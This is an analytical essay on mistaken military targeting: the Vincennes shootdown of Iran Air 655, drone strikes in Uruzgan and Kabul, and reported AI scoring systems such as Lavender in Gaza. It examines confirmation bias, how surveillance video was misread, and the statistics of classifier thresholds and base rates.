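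There were some grounds for guessing that the aircraft was an F-14. Fogarty's list of recent patrols shows that F-14s flew from Bandar Abbas starting at 10:30 on each of the two previous mornings. Flight 655 was due to leave at 9:50 but took off at 10:17, closer to the time the fighters had started than to its own scheduled time. Iranian fighters had also taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships in April. These were good reasons to watch the aircraft closely, but they weren't enough to identify it as an enemy.

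Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision in his endorsement of the report. He argued that the outcome would probably have been the same without the F-14 error, because the aircraft would still have been labeled "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe wrote that Rogers could suspect it of joining the gunboats' attack "until proved otherwise" and added, "The proof never came." He also doubted that the mistaken report of a descent was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

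If Crowe is right, the label mattered more than the misreading. It put the burden of proof on an airliner whose crew probably didn't know that anyone suspected them. The airliner was climbing steadily inside an airway and sending an ordinary transponder code, which suggested it was civilian, but a military aircraft could have done the same. The ship's crew had less than five minutes to decide, so a rule that required proof of innocence was likely to lead to an attack on any airliner that kept approaching and did not answer.

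General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, gave the descent reports more weight and thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Fogarty likewise wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's command system. Crist also said he would correct the instruction to label all aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies.

### After the investigation

Crowe's first public account of the shooting repeated several of the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he described an aircraft outside its normal corridor, diving at more than 500 mph (the ship's figure was 445 knots, or about 512 mph). The tapes, which recorded data independently of what the crew believed, later contradicted all of this. The belief that an F-14 was attacking had affected what people said,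 wrote and remembered, but not the recorded altitude.

The tapes recorded which buttons most of the operators pressed, but not what Rogers, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer did at their displays. Investigators could be more confident about where the airliner was at each second than about what the three most important people in the room were looking at.

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no disciplinary action. Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for not making sure his information was accurate, but Crowe objected and Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Rogers stayed in command until May 1989, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Vincennes IV (CG-49)*. A later section covers how far a commander should answer for acting on subordinates' false reports.

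The equipment drew more criticism than the officers. Fogarty recommended that the navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder read-out follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci planned psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

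Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on who was responsible. Fandom's *Iran Air Flight 655* puts the settlement at $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims. The United States paid ex gratia, meaning without accepting a legal duty to pay. According to The Black Vault, it neither admitted legal liability nor formally apologized in the settlement.

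## Two drone strikes on misread video: Uruzgan 2010 and Kabul 2021

Anyone on the *Vincennes* who checked the airliner's altitude twice could have seen that it was climbing. People watching drone video seldom have a number like that to check. They see small figures or patches of heat and have to decide whether a shape is a rifle, whether a figure is a child and whether a driver is preparing an attack. In Afghanistan in 2010 and 2021, American forces watched civilians for hours, mistook them for enemies and killed them. The cameras worked in both cases, but the people watching had strong expectations about what they would see.

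### What a drone's camera leaves out

The drone over Uruzgan was a Predator with infrared and daylight cameras. The geographer Derek Gregory, in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, traces its video by satellite to Germany and then by cable to the crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The crew therefore saw everything slightly late. Image analysts in Florida and officers at several headquarters in Afghanistan watched the same video.

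The camera has a narrow view, covering a width of 2*d* tan(*θ*/2), where *d* is the distance and *θ* the angle of view. A camera 6 kilometres away with a one-degree view covers about 105 metres, so each pixel in an image 640 pixels wide spans about 16 centimetres. Seen from an angle of 45 degrees, an adult half a metre taller than a child looks only about two pixels taller. If the operator zooms in to a fifth of a degree, the difference grows to about 11 pixels, but the view shrinks to 21 metres and may leave out people standing nearby.

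Infrared cameras work at night because they detect heat, which the screen usually shows in shades of grey. The image does not show the colour of objects or what made a patch warm or cold. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz at about two in the morning and killed 42 people. In *Above the law*, a study of mistaken strikes, Krebs (2023) notes that the crew's infrared sensors could not show the coloured markings and flag that identified the building as a hospital.

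Drone crews also hear nothing from the ground. In *Eyes in the sky*, Gregory quotes the scholar Nasser Hussain, who wrote that people in silent drone footage "seem unalive, even before they are killed". People on the ground may hear an aircraft they cannot see, as one of the women travelling in Uruzgan recalled happening after her group stopped to pray.

### How three vehicles became a convoy

The Uruzgan strike is unusually well documented. Major General Timothy McHale investigated it for the US Army, and his file has more than 2,000 pages, including interviews and a transcript of the drone crew's conversations. The ACLU's *Targeted Killing FOIA Database* (2015) dates the file's release to 20 May 2011, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

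At about three in the morning on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. They intercepted radio messages calling Taliban fighters together for an attack. The crew of a gunship noticed vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village. Three vehicles eventually formed a convoy carrying about 30 people. Most were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had long persecuted. The passengers, who included students, shopkeepers, families and people with medical appointments, were travelling together for safety.

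The soldier coordinating air support suspected the vehicles before the drone arrived. At 4:55 he said "those vehicles are bad" and added that they would have to work on getting "enough to engage" (Holder, 2021, *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*). Nothing specific connected the vehicles to the intercepted messages. When the Predator arrived about 15 minutes later, its crew had been asked to find weapons, and the pilot's first report described "definite tactical movement".

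In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory follows the next three hours through the transcript and McHale's interviews. The crew and the soldiers repeatedly gave ordinary events a hostile meaning:

| What they saw | How they described it | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cold patches on the men's chests | Weapons hidden under clothing | Loose clothing; the passengers were unarmed |
| A third vehicle joining the others | A "grouping of forces", then a "convoy" | People travelling together for safety |
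| Passengers praying at dawn | Something the Taliban do | The usual dawn prayer |
| A struggle, or someone getting help into a truck | "Potential use of human shields" | An adult helping a child aboard |
| The vehicles turning west, away from Khod | A possible flanking manoeuvre | The way to the main road |

The turn west should have been the best evidence against an attack. Two American jets had just flown over, and the ground commander thought their noise had alerted the drivers. At 7:08 the air coordinator said the vehicles were either trying to flank his team or continuing west to avoid contact. Holder points out that the coordinator assumed in both cases that the passengers were fighters. An investigator later asked the coordinator what the vehicles could have done to prevent the strike, and he answered, "travelled north".

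His answer means that some evidence could have changed the belief. But driving towards the soldiers counted as an attack, and driving away as a possible attack by another route. The passengers did not know that they had to turn round and go home to look innocent.

### From children to "military-aged males"

American forces used the label "military-aged male", or MAM, for men and boys who looked old enough to fight. The words describe only age and sex, but soldiers often used them to imply that someone was an enemy. This reversed the legal presumption that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt. In Butler's terms, the label was a frame that made some lives harder to recognise as civilian.

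At 5:34 the analysts in Florida, known as screeners, used the label themselves when they reported a possible weapon on a MAM in one of the trucks. Two minutes later they reported at least one child near another vehicle, and soon afterwards two children. The drone's sensor operator, who controlled the camera, doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report a rifle, then told the air coordinator that there were two "possible children".

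The screeners' messages, as an intelligence officer later read them to McHale, did not have "possible" before "children". The pilot explained that his crew added "possible" when they were unsure of a call. That may be a sensible rule, but the coordinator had no way of knowing that the screeners were more confident than the pilot.

The children's estimated ages then went up. At about 6:20, when the screeners mentioned an adolescent, the sensor operator said that teenagers can fight. At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 military-aged males, no females and two possible children. The coordinator asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about 12, and the pilot passed this on as "early teens". The screeners agreed with "adolescents" and later reduced the number of adolescents to one. The coordinator replied that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon "is just as dangerous".

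In about two minutes, the conversation had moved from whether children were present to whether a child could fight, although nothing in the video had changed and nobody had seen a child holding a weapon. The coordinator told investigators that he had seen teenagers fight on both sides, and that a military-aged male could be as young as 13. His experience was relevant to what an armed 13-year-old might do, but it gave him no reason to think these children were armed.

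The report of "no females" was wrong too. Minutes after the strike, people in the drone crew's control room wondered whether some survivors were wearing burqas. The pilot objected that everyone had been identified as male. The helicopter pilots then reported brightly coloured dresses, and within half an hour the drone crew recognised women and children.

McHale recommended banning the term MAM because it "implies that all adult males are combatants". General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and allied forces in Afghanistan, agreed. Gregory cites later reporting by the journalist Nick Turse, who found that soldiers still used the term and the thinking behind it.

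### Where the doubts went

The ground commander had the authority to order the strike but could not see the vehicles. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) says that he was seven miles away and relied on the Predator crew. The screeners had no direct line to him. They typed messages to an intelligence coordinator in Nevada, the pilot decided what to pass on by radio, and the air coordinator in Khod told the commander.

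At about 7:10 the lead screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area. She then wrote more firmly that they were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking". The intelligence coordinator in Nevada was unconvinced, and the crew never passed the screener's assessment to Khod. The pilot later defended keeping the flanking theory open as "the most conservative call", meaning the safest for the American soldiers. One of McHale's officers thought a conservative call meant not firing.

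The pilot and the officer disagreed about inductive risk. The pilot gave most weight to the danger of missing an attack, while the officer gave most weight to the danger of killing people who were not attacking. Weighing those dangers was the commander's job, and he could not do it properly without knowing that the screeners had a different explanation.

Other messages became more alarming as they were passed on. At 5:36 an operations centre in Kandahar logged that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons", although the drone's crew had reported one possible rifle. Soon afterwards the commander asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews believed his troops were already fighting and took off expecting to help a small team against 35 to 50 Taliban.

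People watching the same video reached opposite conclusions. Colonel Gus Benton, a special forces commander at Bagram, thought the vehicles were still approaching Khod and pressed the staff in Kandahar for a strike. He had not checked a map, and he told investigators he had missed an icon on the screen showing the direction of travel. In Kandahar, the military lawyer Brad Cowan asked how far away the vehicles were, and a soldier measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan saw no hostile act or intent, and he worried that children were likely present. The staff there decided to send helicopters to stop the vehicles and question the passengers.

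The commander in Khod didn't know about that plan, but he had his own reasons to expect an attack. Radio intercepts suggested fighters were gathering, and his outposts reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a warning sign. He later said he had told Kandahar he was about to strike, but an officer there said the staff would have stopped him. Investigators received copies of his reports only up to 6:50, so they could not determine which account was right.

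At 8:46 two helicopters destroyed the vehicles. Holder writes that American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23" dead and 12 injured, and Gregory reports that the army made 23 compensation payments for deaths. Those payments support the elders' count, though Gregory cautions that the exact toll is still unclear.

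### Biased individuals or ordinary work?

McHale blamed the drone crew heavily. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes his finding that they had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. One of his investigators counted 19 passages in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target, and 13 in which they changed the screeners' assessments to fit. The crew's commanding officer replied that the air coordinator in Khod had been leaning towards a strike before the crew arrived.

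Gregory thinks both were partly right. Other people had already interpreted the vehicles as a threat, but the crew enthusiastically joined in and made the threat seem greater. He also warns that the transcript makes readers more likely to blame the crew because it records mainly what the crew said and heard. The public file does not include the full video, the complete chat log or any interview with the sensor operator. McHale recommended reprimands or admonishments for six army officers, so he did not blame only the crew in Nevada. The US Air Force (2010) also stressed that his report described failings among ground units and operations centres as well as its own crew.

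Some sociologists have a different objection. *Targeting Legality* (2018) argues that researchers should study the organisation of drone operations "in its own terms" before debating whether the operations are legal. It uses ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to reason and act in everyday life and in specialised work. *Violence as Work* (Elsey, Mair and Kolanoski, 2018) similarly treats combat as professional work and examines the assessments that soldiers make while doing it.

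Holder applies the approach to Uruzgan. The people involved thought a strike would fit the rules of engagement only if they identified weapons, dealt with the possible presence of women and children, and described the vehicles' movements as hostile. Whenever an obstacle to the strike appeared, someone found a description that removed it. Holder argues that their job gave them a reason to look for whatever would justify a strike, and little reason to ask who the passengers were. He does not accuse them of knowingly targeting civilians.

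His best evidence is that the investigators found it unremarkable when the air coordinator asked whether the children were old enough to count as fighters. They criticised the pilot for changing "children" to "possible children", but described the coordinator as "the most mature voice on the radio".

The screeners watched the same video as the crew but were more willing to report children and to reject the flanking theory, so the images did not force anyone to see an attack. Their incentives also differed. The lead screener, a contractor, told investigators that she had to be completely comfortable with any assessment because a complaint could reach her employer. This supports Holder's view that a person's job affects what they report. However, the screeners agreed with the crew about rifles that did not exist, so caution about their jobs did not prevent every mistake.

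Holder says that nobody can tell from this one case how common such conduct is, and in another paper warns against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from the specialised work of a few individuals. The two explanations can also both be true, since people may be biased and have a job that rewards the bias. Training might help if individuals are the problem, but if the work is the problem, someone needs the job of looking for evidence that the target is innocent, and a way to tell the commander.

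### Eight hours behind a white Toyota

On 26 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports then warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle in another attack. On 29 August, a drone crew saw a white Corolla go to a place they believed ISIS-K used. American forces followed the car with several drones for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it in the courtyard of a home.

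The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Krebs describes the military's first investigation, which US Central Command partly released in 2023 after the *New York Times* sued for it. Analysts had called Ahmadi's driving "evasive" and his route "erratic". They saw men carefully loading objects into the car and took the objects for explosives. They also noticed a motorcycle nearby. When someone closed the courtyard gate behind the car, the analysts thought the car had reached the attack's starting point. The investigation found that analysts had interpreted each sign to fit the original warning.

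This is confirmation bias, and probability theory shows why a long period of watching can make it worse. The odds that a driver is an attacker should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if attacker) / P(observation if innocent).

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. The analysts then make five observations, such as several stops, a careful loading and a closed gate. Each is just as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber, so the probability should stay at 5%. But if the analysts expect a bomber and treat each observation as twice as likely for one, they double the odds five times. The odds become 32 to 19, a probability of about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show how people can become much more confident without learning anything useful.

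The tip was also weaker than it may have sounded, because white Corollas were common in Kabul. Krebs found no sign in the released report that anyone had tried to check the number plate or identify the driver. The analysts might have learned more from either step than from another hour of watching the car from above.

After commanders had approved the strike, a new intelligence report came in that the attackers would wait until the next day. If the report was right, there was more time to find out who was in the car. According to Krebs, the people involved went ahead because they did not want to lose sight of it.

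Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, conducted a second investigation and presented his findings in November 2021. He concluded that confirmation bias and errors in carrying out the strike had led to a tragic mistake, but that the strike had not violated any law, including the law of war. He also said that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the missile launch, but was easy to miss in real time unless a viewer was looking for one.

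That finding helps explain the strike team's mistake, but it does not show that the mistake was unavoidable. The task people are given partly determines whether they look for a child. Central Command's report mentions other obstacles, including trees and an overhanging roof that hid parts of the courtyard. One analyst saw movement from the house but reported having no time to react.

Said proposed using a red team, the military's term for people assigned to challenge the strike team's interpretation. Uruzgan suggests that this could help only if their objections reach the person who decides. The screeners there gave the drone crew a good argument against the flanking theory, but the crew did not pass it on. Krebs similarly recommends that militaries pass disagreements about images on to decision-makers.

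In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that nobody would be disciplined for the Kabul strike. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin had accepted the advice of senior commanders, who did not recommend punishment.

### How reporters corrected the picture

Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". On 10 September the *New York Times* published a video investigation that contradicted the official account. Its reporters visited the house, interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues, and obtained security-camera footage from his office.

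The drone and the office cameras had recorded parts of the same day from different positions. Analysts watching the drone video saw a driver make stops they considered suspicious and men load heavy containers. The reporters established that Ahmadi had stopped to pick up a colleague and his employer's laptop. The office footage showed him filling containers with water, which he was taking home because the supply there had failed.

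The military had also claimed that a second explosion proved the car contained a bomb. Weapons experts who examined evidence from the scene for the newspaper found no sign of a large second blast. On 17 September the Pentagon admitted the strike had been a mistake.

The office camera was much closer than the drone and had a side view. It was also independent in the sense that mattered to Hacking, because nobody had placed it there to find a bomber. Another drone over the same courtyard would have added much less. Several drones followed Ahmadi and gave analysts more angles, but the analysts watched all the footage with the same warning in mind.

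Even the security footage needed explaining, because a container of water can look much like a container of something else. Ahmadi's colleagues could say why he was filling it. Their accounts agreed with the footage, the route and the damage at the house. Witnesses can lie or misremember, and an employer may want to protect a dead employee, but that agreement would have been hard to arrange.

In Uruzgan, the first sign of the mistake came within minutes, when the helicopter crews saw the women's clothes. Soldiers who reached the site found dead civilians and no evidence of insurgents. But in *Eyes in the sky*, Gregory says that McHale uncovered evidence that staff in operations centres had refused to believe the first reports of civilian casualties.

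### Four investigations compared

Krebs compares the Kabul strike with the attack on the Kunduz hospital and two Israeli strikes in Gaza. She divides the failures into three types. Technical failures come from what the equipment can show or from a fault in it. Cognitive failures come from the way people interpret information. Human-machine failures arise when people use the equipment, for example when vivid video distracts them from a written report, or when automation bias leads them to trust it too much. Her findings can be summarised like this:

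| Strike | Technical | Cognitive | Human-machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| House in Gaza, 2009 | A grainy image | Took firewood for rocket-propelled grenades | Acted on the image although ground troops had sent civilians to the house |
| Beach in Gaza, 2014 | Could not distinguish children from adults | Expected Hamas fighters | Fired again before anyone answered the operators' question about civilians |
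| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Infrared hid the markings; sensors pointed at the wrong place | Took a covered gateway for the arched gate they were looking for | Lost their bearings when equipment failed |
| Car in Kabul, 2021 | Trees and a roof blocked the view | Took errands for preparations | Kept watching the car despite a report of a delay |

The beach strike is the clearest example of an instrument unsuited to its task. On 16 July 2014 Israeli forces expected Hamas fighters to meet at a compound by Gaza's harbour. When drone operators saw figures run in, the forces fired a missile that killed one. As the others fled along the public beach, a second missile killed three more. All four were boys aged 10 or 11 from the Bakr family. Four other children were injured.

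Israel's attorney general acknowledged that observers on the ground could easily see that they were children. Journalists at a nearby hotel had photographed them minutes earlier. But the state argued that the forces could not have recognised this from the drone video, and an expert it consulted agreed that this would have been very difficult. The state also said that the forces had used the video to make sure no civilians were present, which they could not have done if they were unable to tell a boy from a fighter in it.

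The state also relied on a naval intelligence officer who said that children and men run differently, and that he "had a feeling" the figures were adults. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could tell children from adults. Krebs thinks it more likely that the officer's expectations influenced his judgement. The operators asked over the radio where the compound ended because they worried about civilians on the beach. Krebs found no sign that anyone answered before the second missile.

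Her three types are useful because they call for different remedies. A better camera might have shown the firewood in Gaza, but it would not have shown what was in Ahmadi's containers in Kabul. Her explanations are less certain when she names particular biases. For Kabul she suggests confirmation bias, anchoring on a first impression, judging by resemblance to a familiar scenario, and overestimating a danger because a recent attack comes easily to mind. All four would lead people who expect a bomber to see one, so the outcome alone cannot show which of them caused the mistake. The human-machine column also involves some guesswork, because the investigations rarely recorded what else commanders had considered.

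### What a sample of failures cannot show

Krebs calls her evidence anecdotal, and she chose cases in which militaries had admitted mistakes and released enough information to study. She says drone video supplies essential information about targets and nearby civilians, and she wants militaries to use it better rather than do without it.

Failures alone cannot show how often video misleads people. Suppose commanders order 1,000 strikes, 20 of which hit civilians by mistake, and in all 20 the people watching expected to see an enemy. If they also expected an enemy in the other 980, their expectation does not distinguish the bad strikes from the good ones. If they expected an enemy in only 480 of the others, the error rate is 20 in 500 when people expect an enemy and zero when they do not. An investigator would need records of the successful strikes to tell which case is true, because the 20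 failures are the same in both.

The sample also leaves out strikes that never took place because someone noticed a civilian. Gregory describes an earlier strike, in Kunduz, that might have been one of them. In September 2009 the Taliban hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck in a river, and villagers gathered to collect the fuel. American pilots saw the crowd on their screens, hesitated to attack and suggested scaring people away first. A German commander overruled them, and the bombing killed at least 60 civilians. If he had listened, the video would have helped prevent a massacre, and probably nobody would have investigated it at length.

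Broader evidence comes from a 2013 study by Larry Lewis, cited by Gregory, which used military data from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. It found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft, which is a reason not to assume that longer observation makes strikes safer. The study doesn't isolate the effect of video, because drones and conventional aircraft may have had different missions, and drone crews often supplied the video for other aircraft's strikes, as they did in Uruzgan.

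Undiscovered mistakes are missing as well. Holder quotes an intelligence source who told *The Intercept* that the military would record a man killed in a strike as an enemy unless evidence showed otherwise. Under such a rule, the military could record a mistaken strike on men in a remote place as a success. Ahmadi worked for an American organisation in a capital full of journalists, and his office had security cameras. Most people whom drone crews watch do not have that much evidence to clear them.

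## Scoring people as suspected militants in Gaza

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, some Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person they approved for bombing, according to people who did the work. By comparison, American analysts watched Zemari Ahmadi's car for about eight hours before the Kabul strike. The people who did the work in Gaza say software had scored almost everyone there on how likely they were to be a militant, and that the officers checked only that a person with a high score was a man. The Israeli military denies this. Nearly all the evidence comes from anonymous officers or the military itself, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

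### What the officers described

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages. Intelligence officers say the Israeli military then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. In earlier wars, the only members it had bombed in their homes were senior commanders, and officers had researched each one first. Officers could not research tens of thousands of junior members in the same way.

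The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published two investigations of the software the military used instead. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence and covers the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told an interviewer that the military once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 "the machine" produced 100 a day. A person who worked in the targeting unit said staff followed a checklist and their superiors judged them by the number of targets they generated.

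+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. It concerns Lavender, which marks people, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks them. These were its main claims about Lavender:

| Subject | Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | Officers, number not given |
| Output | A score from 1 to 100 for almost every resident | Officers, number not given |
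| People marked | As many as 37,000 at the peak | Four of the six officers |
| Errors | About 10% of those marked | Officers, number not given |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the person was male | "B.", a senior officer |
| Civilians who could be killed with each junior militant | Up to 15 or 20 | Two of the officers |

The officers said they checked for men because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, have no women. B. said listening to a voice was enough for this check. After that, an officer still had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but nobody had to look at the intelligence behind the score.

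Where's Daddy? tracked the phones of marked people and alerted an officer when one of those people seemed to have come home. According to B., Lavender's most common mistake was to mark someone who was carrying a militant's phone, such as the militant's son or older brother. The system had located the phone correctly, but an outdated record linked it to the militant. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

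### The military's denial

The Guardian published the military's full reply in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In it, the military calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) set out its procedures in an article it last updated in October 2026. Under these procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. If the Gospel suggests a building to look at, the analyst must examine the reasons for the suggestion. Nobody may treat a person as a target just because Lavender lists them.

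The military's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", who headed the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology. If it was another system, the description of Lavender as a database could be true, but the broader denial would be false unless the military had since stopped using that system.

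The military's denial that strikes were approved automatically is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because the military was describing its rules while the officers were describing what their units did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

### What later reporters found

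Two American newspapers published their own investigations in December 2024. The *Washington Post*, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three confirmed that Lavender gave each person a score. They said the score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

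Two people told the *Post* that the military originally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no confirmation, and another person said that at times the only confirmation needed was that the target was male. The *Post* also found that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere.

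In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reported for the *New York Times* that practice varied between units. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that held suspects' phone numbers and home addresses. This fits the military's description, but a database can also contain scores.

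The later reports therefore support +972's account of some units but suggest that it was too sweeping for the whole army. Some of the timing is also unclear. +972's sources said the military approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one of the six officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking systems a few weeks into the war.

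Nobody has published a count of the strikes that began with a Lavender score, or of the people killed in them who were not militants. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, infers from the reported error rate that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. An error rate of a tenth among the 37,000 people marked would mean that about 3,700 were marked wrongly, but the military did not necessarily attack all of them.

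### Loose labels teach a loose category

According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in Colonel Yoav's lecture used "positive unlabeled learning". The developers give the software a list of people they believe to be militants and data on a much larger population whose status they don't know. The software looks for traits that are more common among people on the list, then searches for those traits in everyone else.

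The list contains only some of the militants, so the software has to allow for those it doesn't know about. If *c* is the share of all members who are already on the list, and the list is a random sample of members, then for people with a given set of traits

P(on the list) = *c* × P(member).

Suppose the list contains a fifth of all members, and 6% of the people with a certain pattern of phone contacts are on it. Then 0.06 / 0.2 = 30% of the people with that pattern are members. This calculation assumes that the known members were a random sample of all members, which they probably were not. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If the list consisted mainly of commanders, the software would have learned what commanders' phone records look like and used that to search for junior operatives.

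The list may also have included people who were not militants. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who do jobs such as rescue and firefighting. He said the training data also included data from employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

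A small number of such examples can have a large effect. Suppose a training list contains 80 fighters and 20 rescue workers. All the rescue workers often call an emergency dispatcher, but only 1% of the fighters and 1% of the general population do. About 21% of the people on the list then make these calls, 21 times the rate in the general population. The software will treat the calls as a strong sign of militancy, although fighters are no more likely to make them than the general population. It will give high scores to other rescue workers, and perhaps to nurses and ambulance drivers.

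The officers reported errors of this kind, saying that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of known operatives. They said it also marked people who shared a name and nickname with an operative. One officer asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, counted as an operative. More data could not settle that question, because it is about how the category should be defined.

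The war probably also made some of the traits less informative. Changing address often may be suspicious in peacetime, but by late November 2023 Israel's offensive had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, according to the UN. One of +972's sources said Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. If the developers didn't adjust for this, the software would have raised the scores of people fleeing the bombing.

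*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that AI targeting systems classify people rather than just observe them, and the way the software is trained supports that claim. Radeljić also accuses Israel of genocide, but that charge depends largely on what its leaders intended, so the training process can't settle it.

### A threshold that follows demand

Someone also had to set the threshold. Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* describes how values become "frozen into codes, electronic thresholds, and computer applications", a phrase that Fitzgerald's *Death by Data* (2025) applies to data-driven killing. In Gaza, however, the threshold reportedly changed with the demand for targets. B. told +972 that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and that the number of people marked depended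 on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition became broader, the system started marking police officers and civil defence workers.

Other officers described the same pressure. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force had used up much of its list of carefully vetted targets within days. Five said that the military encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

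A threshold ought to depend on how bad it is to kill a civilian compared with missing a fighter, and neither of these changes because a list has run out. A quota works the other way round, by fixing the number of targets and letting the threshold fall until there are enough. The following invented figures show what can happen:

| Score | People | Members | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
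| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 80–89 | 15,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| 70–79 | 40,000 | 6,000 | 15% |

With a threshold of 90, nine out of ten people on the list are members. If officers lower the threshold to 80, that share falls to 60%, and only 40% of the newly added people are members. Officers will attack these people next if they have already worked through the higher scores. At 70, only 15% of the new names are members, so an officer who still assumes the system is 90% accurate would greatly overestimate how many of them are.

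The officers' 90% figure came from a check of several hundred people Lavender had marked. It could apply only to the threshold and software version in use at the time. According to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), Unit 8200 adjusted the algorithm and its search settings during the first weeks of the war.

### What "90% accurate" could mean

Even with a fixed threshold, "90% accurate" can have very different meanings. As an illustration, take 1,000,000 adults, of whom 3% are members of an armed group. A system catches 90% of the members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags

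0.90 × 30,000 = 27,000 members and

0.05 × 970,000 = 48,500 others.

The system finds nine in ten members, but only 27,000 of the 75,500 people it flags are members. Almost two-thirds of those flagged are innocent because members are a small share of the people it scores.

Checking that each flagged person is a man would help, but not enough. If all the members are men and half of the wrongly flagged people are women, the check would remove 24,250 people. This would raise the share of members among those left to about 53%, so nearly half would still be wrongly flagged.

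Saying that 90% of the people flagged are members would be a very different claim. For it to be true, a system that finds 27,000 members could wrongly flag no more than 3,000 other people. That is about 0.3% of the non-members, compared with 5% in the example.

To find out which claim is true, investigators could take a random sample of the people flagged, establish who each of them was, and calculate the share who were members. To find out how many members the system misses, they would need a separate group of known members whom the developers had not used for training.

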